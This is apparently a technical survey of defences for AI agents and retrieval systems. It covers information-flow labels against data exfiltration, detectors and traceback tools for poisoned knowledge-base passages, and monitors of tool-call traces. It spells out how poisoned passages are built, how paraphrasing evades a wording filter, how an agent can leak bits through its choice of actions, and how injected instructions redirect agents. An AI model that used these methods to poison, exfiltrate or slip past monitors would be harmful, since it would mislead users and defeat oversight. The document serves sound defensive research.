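Provenance tracking labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and carries those labels forward to whatever the model produces. It does not depend on recognising an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system built on this principle.

FIDES uses two labels. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The other is the set of people allowed to read the data. If the model computes a result z from inputs x and y, then z is trusted only if x and y both are, and

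readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both inputs may read the result. The system applies this to everything in the model's input because it can't tell which parts the model actually used.

Before a tool call, FIDES can check whether only trusted data led to the call and whether every recipient is allowed to read the data being sent. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a newer version of the work, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a call that sends data out proceed if it passes either check. If only trusted data led to the call, they presume the disclosure is intentional. If every recipient is allowed to read the data, an attacker gains nothing by having it sent.

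A monitor can turn this into an alarm rule. Let S be the set of people who may read the data in an outgoing request, and R the set of people who will receive it. The monitor raises an alarm if any part of the request is untrusted and R contains someone who is not in S. For the Alder email, the labels are as follows.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email | no | the outsider and the manager |
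| Alder price file | yes | the manager and her sales team |
| Assistant's answer | no | the manager |
| Request to the outside server | no | the manager |

The monitor does not flag showing the answer to the manager, since she is allowed to read everything in it, but it flags the request, because that would send the data to whoever runs the server. It does not need to determine whether the email contained instructions, and the attacker could not have changed the result by rewording the email.

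FIDES as published would not have made this check by default. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they note that their system can also check replies. In EchoLeak, the data left through the reply. A monitor therefore has to treat any address that the user's software will contact automatically as an outgoing message to the server's operator.

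An after-the-fact monitor could apply the same rule to stored traces by looking up each retrieved document's origin and permissions. It would need the optional document identifiers and a record of the permissions at the time of retrieval, because they may change before an analyst checks.

The rule's weakness is that labels spread. Once the input includes an outside email, everything the model writes is labeled untrusted, and a private file likewise makes it all private. If a legitimate answer about Alder included the supplier's logo, loading the image from the supplier's website would set off the same alarm as the attack. Reddy and Gujral suggest that assistants should use only internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for external ones. That would keep the hostile email away from the price file, but the manager would have to remember to ask for outside mail whenever she needed it.

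### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES limits the spread by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send someone on Slack a summary of her three latest emails. The planner requests the emails, but the system stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then calls a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. That summary goes into another variable, which the planner passes to the messaging tool without reading it. An instruction in an email could still corrupt the summary, but it could not change the tool or the recipient.

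Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. For example, when the user wants a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting, the separate model can return a yes or no. A policy may let the planner act on that answer, even though it came from untrusted text, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. If the planner reads the whole email instead, its input becomes untrusted and the checks restrict what it can do next.

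Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. With checks, none did, once the team had reviewed the cases that AgentDojo scored wrongly. The checks also reduced task completion. Averaged equally across the four areas, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES 50%. The paper's reported gain of 8% compares FIDES with the ordinary agent under the same checks, which averaged 42%. Some of the failures were intended. For instance, many banking tasks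 tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which the policy forbids.

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look too good, because real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can plan around them, and counted how often each agent needed a person. With GPT-5, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 72.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, with 52 approvals across the successful ones. PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% without any approvals and 80.0% with about seven approvals in total, so the benchmark no longer shows a loss of completed tasks with a strong model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA still fell behind, at 61.4% against 72.2%, and an office task cost an average of 3.9 cents, compared with 1.0 cent for an ordinary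 agent with labels.

The protection also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company has no such list of attacks for its own systems. If it labelled a shared folder as trusted and an outsider could edit a file there, the rule would not flag instructions in that file. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier had cleared it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way. Any injection the classifier missed would then also pass the provenance check.

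Even when the labels are correct, a smaller leak remains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee ignores information that escapes through the agent's choice of actions. An agent might open one public web page if the Alder price is above a million euros and another if it is below. Neither request contains private text, but someone who can see which page the agent opened learns one bit about the price. Twenty such choices could distinguish about a million possible values. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because closing it would block almost all outside requests once the agent had read private data.

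### A summary the user really wants to send

Suppose the outside email comes from a genuine supplier who wants to know how the Alder project is going, and the manager tells an agent to write a summary and send it to him. If the summary covers only the supplier's own email, the rule raises no alarm, because he may read everything in it. But the manager wants the summary to draw on internal project files. The email and the files are then in the same input, so the outgoing message has the same labels as the request in the attack, and the rule raises an alarm.

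FIDES can avoid this false alarm by hiding the body of the email from the planner. The manager's trusted instruction specifies who should receive the summary, and the mail server can confirm the sender's address. The planner reads the project files, writes the summary and sends it. Because the planner never sees the supplier's text, the system can treat the disclosure as the manager's own decision.

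This no longer works if the summary has to answer questions in the supplier's email, because some model must then read the email together with the files. The separate model without tools could do so, which would keep the choice of tool and recipient trusted, but the supplier's text could then influence which private facts go into the message. An attacker posing as a supplier could ask for a routine update and hide a line requesting the lowest price the company would accept. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that would allow the price to be sent, because it requires a trusted recipient but lets the message text depend on untrusted content. They also mention a stricter policy that requires the message text to be trusted, which would block the price but also every honest reply of this kind.

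The labels cannot separate these cases, so a person must decide. Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user either to approve a single action or to endorse a piece of data, which the system then treats as trusted. Endorsement saves effort when an email lists ten jobs, since one answer replaces ten approvals. It is riskier for the supplier's email, because the manager would be vouching for text that may include a line she can't see. Approval shows her the finished message, so she may notice the price. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that such requests also show the labels and where the data came from. They left out a general permission to release private data, reasoning that whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

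A manager with approval fatigue may still overlook the price. If the message has already been sent, an analyst investigating the alarm can check the manager's original instruction, which would show that she wanted to send the supplier a summary, but not whether she wanted it to include the price.

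## Poisoned knowledge bases: finding the planted passage

A passage planted in a knowledge base may contain only a false statement, in which case the damage is a wrong answer. Unlike the EchoLeak email, which instructed an assistant to send data out, such a passage produces no outgoing request for a monitor to check. Provenance labels do not help either if the company trusts the whole store. The monitor has to find the planted text among the retrieved passages or trace it back from the wrong answer.

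### What a planted passage must do

*PoisonedRAG* described this problem in 2024, and researchers still commonly test detectors against its attack. Each planted passage must be among the K passages that the retriever returns for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's chosen false answer when it is the model's only context (the generation condition).

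These conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but would supply no answer. The attack therefore joins two texts, P = S ⊕ I. The attacker writes I so that it makes the model give the false answer, then puts S in front of it to bring the whole passage closer to the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S. If the retriever is public, the attacker can use its parameters to compute a better S.

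The team tested the attack on Natural Questions, a set of search questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The store held 2,681,468 genuine passages, and the attacker could neither read them nor query the model. With five planted passages per question, the system gave the attacker's chosen false answer to 97% of the target questions. Two simple defences, rewording the question and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability, did not stop the attack.

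However, the test favoured the attacker. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, notes that when an attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, the planted ones can fill the whole context. The test then measures whether a model repeats what it is given, but not how it handles conflicting evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead limits the attacker to one passage per question. In this attack, called CorruptRAG, the attacker writes a passage claiming that many outdated sources give the true answer and that the latest data confirm the false one.

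Korn used CorruptRAG to compare four RAG designs on 921 questions from Natural Questions, all with GPT-5-mini. The ordinary design reads ten passages once. The agentic design can search repeatedly. The debate design gives each of the ten passages to a separate model instance, and the instances then debate. A recursive language model writes code to search and compare a much larger body of text, typically about 2,600 passages. Korn also tested a plainly written false passage that made no claim about other sources. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns count only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted passage reached the model.

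| Design | Correct without attack | Misled by a plain false passage | Misled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

The choice of design clearly matters, but Korn could not determine why. The recursive model may reason better about contradictions, or the planted passage may carry less weight among 2,600 others. The debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41% of questions even without an attack, which Korn thinks may be partly due to differences from the original implementation.

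None of the designs reliably warned the user. Under CorruptRAG, the share of answers that were correct and also pointed out the contradiction ranged from 7.5% for the ordinary design to 21.6% for debate, as scored by a judging model. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the model's positive verdicts, so the true shares are probably lower. An operator who wants a warning needs a separate detector.

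### Five passages compared with each other

In the Berlin example, suppose the company's documents tell staff to book through the travel desk, while the planted text sends them to the attacker's website. An employee asks how to book, and the system retrieves five passages. A monitor can compare each passage's embedding with the other four and use a small model to find contradictions. Suppose two passages that agree have a cosine similarity of 0.80, and two that disagree have 0.50.

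If one passage is planted, each honest passage agrees with three others and disagrees with one, so its mean similarity to the others is (3 × 0.80 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.725. The planted passage disagrees with all four, so its mean is 0.50. If four are planted, each planted passage has a mean of 0.725 and the honest one has a mean of 0.50.

| Case | Passages | Similarity to the question | Mean similarity to the other four | Passages it contradicts |
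|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted | 4 honest | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.725 | 1 |
| One planted | 1 planted | 0.93 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Four planted | 1 honest | 0.82 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Four planted | 4 planted | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.725 | 1 |

Dropping the passage least like the others works when one retrieved passage is planted and the rest are honest. When four of five are planted and agree with each other, the same rule removes the only honest passage. Checking for contradictions between passages fails in the same way, because both methods favor the majority, which the attacker supplied.

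A monitor can still detect the planted passages by their similarity to the question, because each one begins by repeating it. But a genuine FAQ page also repeats the question, so a monitor that flagged close matches would flag some of the company's most useful documents.

### Filters on the retrieved set

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, reduce the majority problem by retrieving 50 passages, among which five planted ones are a small minority. Their filter can make three checks before the passages reach the model:

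- The clustering check computes new embeddings with a second model, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps only the largest. If no cluster is clearly the largest, it keeps everything.
- The wording check compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if their overlap exceeds a threshold of 0.8.
- The knowledge check asks a language model to answer the question from memory, then compares each passage's claim with that answer. It drops a passage only for a strong contradiction with no evidence of a legitimate update, and keeps any passage that it cannot judge.

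The team sampled 100 questions from each of three public question sets and planted five passages per question. Together, the clustering and wording checks reduced the attack's success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The checks added about 12 milliseconds per question.

Most of this protection came from the wording check, which on its own cut the success rate on Natural Questions to 4%. An attacker can evade it by paraphrasing the question at the start of each passage. When the team did this, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50, and the wording check removed almost none of them. The attack then succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 45% without any filter. Adding the knowledge check lowered the success rate to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds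 per question.

Munir and colleagues measure attack success rates rather than recall, but we can estimate recall for the paraphrased attack from their counts. With clustering and wording checks, 2.51 of the 5 planted passages remained, so the filter caught about half. It removed about 17 passages per question in total, including roughly 14.6 of the 45 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 32%. A system with 50 passages can often do without a third of them, but an analyst could not investigate that many alarms.

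When the system retrieved only five passages, the filter failed and attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time. The team attributes this to unreliable clustering with so few candidates. With five planted passages per question, there may also have been little legitimate text to keep. This limits the filter's use on stored traces, which usually contain only the passages the application gave the model. To apply the filter after the fact, a monitor would have to rerun the search and retrieve more passages, ideally from a copy of the knowledge base as it was at the time of the original search.

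*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines five signals for each retrieved passage: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within the passage, contradictions with other passages, and distance from the average embedding of the retrieved set. It weights each passage's result by the passage's similarity to the question. It then combines the weighted results with two other measures, how far the passages support the answer and how well they agree with each other, and flags the case if the final score is below 0.5.

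They tested the detector on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each run had 100 cases, 15 of them with an altered source document. The detector caught all 15 when the alteration was an appended instruction, 8 when it was an appended contradiction, 3 when it was a misleading qualifier, and none when it was a name or number swapped in place. On a mixture of alterations, its recall was 40%, with no false positives among the 85 harmless cases. With only 15 altered documents, the 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 20% to 64%.

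The swapped names and numbers are hard to detect by looking for suspicious text. If someone changes a hotel limit from 160 to 260 euros in the travel policy, the sentence is as fluent and relevant as before. A monitor could discover the change by comparing the policy with an earlier version or another document that states the limit, but not from the sentence alone. In a separate test on 40 secure-coding rules, the detector caught 58% of swaps because some conflicted with other rules, but only 29% of its alarms were correct.

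The detector's results also depended on how the answering model writes. With Llama 3.3 it raised no false alarms on the mixed attacks, but with Qwen 3.5 it flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 harmless cases. Qwen's cautious phrasing made its answers appear less supported by the passages. Giri and colleagues could reduce these errors by choosing a threshold for each model. The checks took about 14.7 seconds per question, mostly because the team ran them on an ordinary processor. At that speed, they are better suited to reviewing answers afterward than to live conversation.

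### Attention inside the model

Signs that the model was unsure are a poor way to detect poisoned answers, because the model can be more certain of them than of clean ones. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the model assigned higher probabilities to the words of poisoned answers, and that these answers varied less when they ran the same question ten times. Planted passages state the false answer plainly, which leaves the model with little uncertainty.

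They therefore examined attention, the set of weights that controls how much each token in the input contributes to the token being generated. For each passage, they add up the attention its tokens receive while the model writes its answer and divide by the passage's length. They then scale the five results so that they sum to 1. If wₖ is the share for passage k, the entropy

H = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ

measures how evenly the model spreads its attention. Five equal shares give H = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If a planted passage receives 80% and each of the other four receives 5%, H falls to 0.78. Their detector, D-SCAN, feeds this and related measures, for whole passages and for single tokens, into a linear classifier. The passage with the largest share is also the natural place for an analyst to start.

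The team tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. For the poisoned cases, they replaced two of the five retrieved passages with PoisonedRAG texts. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one (0.5 is chance), but not recall or the false-positive rate. The AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 with measurements from ten answers per question, and between 0.80 and 0.88 with a single answer, which is all a live system would normally have. The team calls the method lightweight but does not report its delay in seconds.

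*RevPRAG* had already used activations for this purpose in 2024. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75. The team also tested a much simpler method, asking an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether the retrieved passages contained poison. Its F1 scores were within 0.02 of D-SCAN's on all three question sets, though larger Qwen models did worse. D-SCAN had a clearer lead in AUC, but an operator who cannot read a rented model's attention might get similar results by asking a small model.

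Two situations could mislead a detector based on concentration. If a question needs only one fact and one honest passage contains it, the model may reasonably concentrate on that passage. Attention can also be spread almost evenly when most of the passages are planted. Suppose the Berlin example has four planted passages that each receive 24% of the attention, while the honest one receives 4%. The entropy is then 1.50, close to that of an even spread. Ren and colleagues always planted two of five passages, so their results do not show how D-SCAN would perform when most are planted.

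*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that handles this case by looking for words that strongly influence the model's output in several passages. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each token's embedding would affect the output. For each passage, TRACE finds the words that most affect the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". Words that rank highly in several passages become candidates. TRACE then repeats the calculation with each candidate as the output and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across passages. In the Berlin example, the name of the attacker's website would probably appear in all four planted passages.

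Chen and colleagues tested the method against PoisonedRAG with five planted passages and five retrieved. With balanced settings, its recall averaged 88% and its false-positive rate 13% across three small models. However, genuine passages can also agree with each other. When the team selected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. A company with consistent policy documents would have many such cases.

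### Tracing back from a complaint

A monitor that sees only agreement and disagreement cannot tell which side is false. A user who reports a wrong answer supplies that information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such reports in a system called RAGForensics. It works in a loop:

1. It takes the reported question and wrong answer, and retrieves the top K passages for the question.
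2. For each passage, it asks a language model whether the passage leads to the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to disregard its own background knowledge.
3. It removes the passages that the model blames and retrieves again, until K passages have passed the check.

In the Berlin example with four planted passages, an employee reports that the assistant sent her to an unknown website. RAGForensics would remove the four passages that name the site and keep the one about the travel desk. The next search would retrieve legitimate documents that the planted ones had pushed out of the top five.

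*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later system built by some of the same researchers. RAGOrigin first selects the passages to examine. It ranks all passages in the store by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of K, and gives the model one group at a time. It stops once at least half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first five Berlin passages produce the website and the next five produce the travel desk, it examines those ten.

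RAGOrigin then gives each passage three scores. One is its embedding similarity to the question. The other two are the probabilities that a small language model assigns to the question and to the wrong answer, given the passage. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and sorts the passages into two clusters. It flags the passages in the cluster with the higher average as planted.

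The RAGOrigin team compared both systems on five question sets with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They used nine attacks, planted five passages per question, and collected 100 successful cases of each attack on each set. Five of the attacks, including PoisonedRAG, try to make the RAG system give a chosen false answer. On Natural Questions, RAGForensics caught at least 99% of the passages planted by these attacks and wrongly flagged 4–5% of the harmless ones. The other four attacks make the RAG system refuse to answer, and RAGForensics missed 61–80% of their planted passages. According to the RAGOrigin team, instructions in those passages also misled the model judging them.

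Across all nine attacks, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. Removing the flagged passages stopped the attacks almost every time. RAGOrigin also still worked when the user phrased the question differently from the attacker.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Added delay | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, clustering and wording | about 49% of paraphrased plants | about 32% | 12 ms | 50 retrieved passages |
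| Giri and colleagues | 40% on mixed alterations | 0 of 85 | 14.7 s | retrieved passages and answer |
| D-SCAN | AUC only | AUC only | no figure | model's attention weights |
| TRACE | 88% | 13%, or 39% when honest passages agree | about 1 to 9 s | model's gradients |
| RAGForensics | 99–100% for false answers, 20–39% for refusals | up to 5% | 5 to 17 s in tests by Chen and colleagues | user complaint, store and retriever |
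| RAGOrigin | about 99% or more | up to 3% | 1.3 to 2.2 s on a server with eight GPUs | user complaint, store and retriever |

The rows for TRIS, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin count passages, while those for Giri and colleagues and TRACE count questions. The traceback systems also have an advantage because every case in their main tests began with a successful attack and a correct report, so their recall measures performance after a complaint. An employee who books through the attacker's website may never suspect anything. If users reported one wrong answer in twenty, 95% of the incidents would not lead to an investigation, though a single report could still protect everyone who asked the same question later.

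Complaints can also be misleading, since many wrong answers come from the model's own errors rather than from planted text. RAGOrigin's clustering always produces a higher-scoring group, so the operator must first establish that poisoning caused the error. Its developers treat that as a separate problem, and they also assume that users report honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and if the operator deleted the passages the system flagged, true passages would be lost without the attacker needing write access to the store.

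### A true correction

Now suppose the company closes its travel desk on 1 October and tells staff to book through a new website. For some weeks, the new notice is the only document that mentions the site. When an employee asks about Berlin, the system retrieves the notice with four older documents. The notice contradicts all four and has a mean similarity of 0.50 to them, as the single planted passage did in the earlier example. A filter that removes outliers would delete the only correct passage.

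The wording of a passage can't settle whether it was planted either, because CorruptRAG imitates honest notices that earlier guidance is out of date. The knowledge check in TRIS keeps a passage that contradicts what the model remembers if there is evidence of a legitimate update, but an attacker can write such evidence into the passage. Munir and colleagues tested the check on ten questions about events after the model's training. The model did not know the answers, so it abstained, and the check correctly kept all 50 genuine documents. A model that confidently remembers an outdated answer is a harder case. The model usually has no memory of a company's internal rules, so the check would let both genuine and planted passages through.

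Traceback could even undo the correction. An employee who remembers the travel desk might report the answer about the website as a mistake. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin would both correctly identify the new notice as the source of that answer. If the operator then deleted the notice, the assistant would go back to recommending a desk that no longer exists. Both systems only determine which text caused an answer, so someone still has to decide whether the answer is true.

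Corrections are also much more common than attacks in most companies. If staff made 500 corrections in a year and an attacker planted one passage, a rule that flagged every new contradiction would have a precision of 1 in 501, or 0.2%. Automatically deleting the flagged passages would be worse than having no filter, because it would remove the corrections too and keep the assistant out of date.

Provenance can separate many of these cases. If the store records who added each passage, when, and which document it replaces, a monitor can check whether the notice came from the team responsible for travel policy. Four passages that an unrelated account added on the same afternoon are suspicious even though they agree with each other. This check fails if the attacker controls the travel team's account, and it is much weaker for a store built from public web pages, where nobody has the authority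 to say which page is current.

When the record leaves doubt, the operator can hold the new passage until the document's owner confirms it, or let the assistant show both answers with their dates. Holding it protects users from a planted passage but delays every true correction. A day's delay does little harm for a hotel booking, but for a corrected drug dose in a hospital's guidelines it could be more dangerous than the attack.

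## Detecting attacks from tool-call records: TraceAegis and a 2026 comparison

A planted passage can do more damage when an agent reads it, because the agent may act on it through its tools. A gateway can record each tool call with its arguments and result, but a single call often looks harmless. For the same reason, detectors in ordinary network security analyze events as a sequence, and *ChainWatch* (2026) applies this principle to tool calls. To judge a sequence, such a detector can learn from past runs how one agent normally behaves, or from labelled examples how attacked sessions differ from harmless ones.

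### Learning a clinic agent's routine

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from one agent's past runs. The main example is an agent that tells patients which departments of a clinic to visit and how to prepare. One tool lists the symptom keywords the clinic accepts (A1), and another recommends departments for a set of keywords (A2). Another 18 tools each return the checklist for one department, such as orthopaedics (B), ear, nose and throat (C) or psychiatry (M).

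For a patient with ankle pain and psychological problems, the agent might make the calls A1 → A2 → B → M. It could just as well fetch the checklists in the opposite order, A1 → A2 → M → B. A detector that memorised whole runs would treat the second order as abnormal until it had seen a run that used it. With 18 departments there are 306 ordered pairs to memorise, and some patients need three departments.

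TraceAegis removes such differences by sorting the tools into levels. It first gives each tool its earliest position in any run, then adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. A1 ends up on level 1, A2 on level 2 and the department tools on level 3. TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable, so it splits both runs above into the same two units, A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M. Eighteen such units cover every combination of departments.

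For each unit, a language model reads the recorded arguments and results and writes a rule that links a condition to an action. For example, if knee pain led to an orthopaedics visit in one past run and arm pain did in another, the model merges the two into a rule that knee or arm pain should precede such a visit.

TraceAegis first checks the order of calls in a new run. If the agent calls orthopaedics before A1, the run contains a unit that no past run contained, so TraceAegis flags it. If a patient reports foot pain and the agent calls A1 → A2 → C, the run passes the order check because other patients have reached ear, nose and throat by the same route. A language model then compares the patient's symptoms with the rule for that unit. The run fails this check for meaning because foot pain resembles none of the symptoms that led there before.

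TraceAegis uses only each tool's inputs, its outputs and the order of the calls, since operators often cannot obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning. This makes it easy to attach to a gateway but limits its check for meaning. If a hidden instruction made the agent pass "ear pain" to A2 when the patient had written "foot pain", the gateway would record ear pain followed by a visit to ear, nose and throat, and TraceAegis would presumably accept the run because the two match.

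The check is also lenient by design. The model's instructions are to accept a set of conditions if at least one item resembles an expected one, and to ignore extra items. Patients describe the same symptom in many ways, so a strict comparison would raise many false alarms. But an attacker might exploit the leniency by adding a harmful argument alongside a familiar one.

### How well TraceAegis worked

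Liu and colleagues built a second agent, which submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer, and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from each agent. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent made calls in an order never seen in normal runs. For example, a user asked the clinic agent to search the disk for sensitive files, or a tool's result contained an instruction to ignore earlier commands. In the other half, the calls came in a normal order but their content was wrong. For example, the clinic agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Many of these runs resemble malfunctions more than attacks.

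The team's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It is high only if both are high. For each model, the table compares the score from judging the runs directly with the score from writing and checking rules for TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
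| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues give F1 scores of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing. Their detailed results show the reverse for DeepSeek-V3, so they probably swapped the two.

The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per scenario, which would leave 1,000 normal runs for learning. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. Flagging every run in an evenly split test would give an F1 of 0.667, so Gemma's 0.666 on the clinic runs is no better than that.

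Splitting runs into units accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's clinic score fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules combined the symptoms of unrelated departments. Removing the rules instead lowered the score only to 0.908. The rules mattered more for purchase requests that followed a familiar route to the wrong division. GPT-OSS-120B detected 13 of 150 such runs on its own and 130 as part of TraceAegis.

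The team also tried the detector on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, including a runtime check followed by a report. In one attack, testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent fetched, which made it write the report before the check. In another, they replaced an ordinary web address with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the company's normal runs it flagged.

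These agents follow fairly fixed routines. A programming assistant may use its tools in a different order for every task, so its past runs would be much less useful for judging the next one. A company would also have to be sure that its past runs contained no attacks. TraceAegis keeps every relation it learns, so if one of those runs were an attacker's, it would treat the attacker's sequence as normal.

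### Metadata against content

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on labelled sessions from many tasks and tested which parts of the records the classifiers need. Zavrak represents each session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. One kind of edge connects each call to the next. Another kind connects two calls if text from the earlier call's result appears in the later call's arguments. If an agent reads a file and then emails its contents, both kinds of edge connect the two calls.

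Each node carries a description of its call. The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the result and a number computed from the arguments, which shows whether two calls had the same arguments but not what those arguments were. The content version contains a 384-number embedding of the arguments and another of the result. A small public model computes each embedding from the first 512 characters of the text.

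Some of the classifiers were graph neural networks, which update each call's numbers using those of the connected calls and then combine them into a description of the session. For the classifiers that ignored the edges, Zavrak pooled the embeddings by taking the mean and maximum of each number across all calls, which gives 1,536 numbers regardless of session length. One of these classifiers, XGBoost, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

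The main data came from RAS-Eval, a collection of agent sessions on 80 tasks such as managing calendars, handling files and searching the web. It has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls. Zavrak also used ATBench, which has 502 harmless and 497 unsafe sessions involving 2,084 tools.

Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, called AUC in the D-SCAN tests. It is the chance that a random attacked session scores higher than a random harmless one. It also equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the alarm threshold changes. Suppose two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The attacked session scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

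With metadata alone, the best-performing graph network, GraphSAGE, had an AUROC of 0.640 on RAS-Eval, and it reached 0.917 with content. The metadata result varied widely over three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.106, but the 0.277 difference is much larger.

The comparison is relevant to products such as Claude Code, which by default export tool names and result sizes but omit most arguments and results. It doesn't cover everything in those exports, because Zavrak's metadata had no timings, token counts or approval records. The attacks in RAS-Eval also mostly changed the contents of calls rather than the choice of tools, which is the hardest kind of attack to detect from metadata.

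The next table shows the results with content. Recall and the false-positive rate use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | RAS-Eval: AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | ATBench: AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% | 0.762 | 64.3% | 26.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% | 0.743 | 65.3% | 31.4% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% | 0.784 | 61.3% | 21.1% |
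| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 0.758 | 64.3% | 27.4% |

XGBoost on pooled embeddings beat every graph network on RAS-Eval, and the much simpler logistic regression matched the best graph network, so the graph edges added little on this data. Random forest and XGBoost had almost the same AUROC, but random forest flagged nearly three times as many harmless sessions. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an operator has to choose one.

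On ATBench the best AUROC was 0.784, and XGBoost flagged more than a quarter of the harmless sessions. Zavrak attributes these results to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, typically two or three tool calls, which give a classifier less text to analyze.

The RAS-Eval results may also be too favourable. Eight language models produced the harmless sessions, but all the attacks targeted a single model, GLM-4-Flash. A classifier could have learned to recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a session, but could not rule out that content did, because GLM-4-Flash had produced too few harmless sessions for a fair comparison.

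### When training and test share tasks

Researchers usually split a data set at random into training and test sessions. RAS-Eval contains about 55 sessions per task, so a random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets. If most training sessions with a certain pattern of calendar calls were attacked, a classifier could label every session with that pattern an attack. It would do well on the test by recognising the task, but fail when a company gave the agent a new task.

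Zavrak measured this by training the same graph network under both kinds of split. The stricter split used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, with no task in more than one group.

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 |

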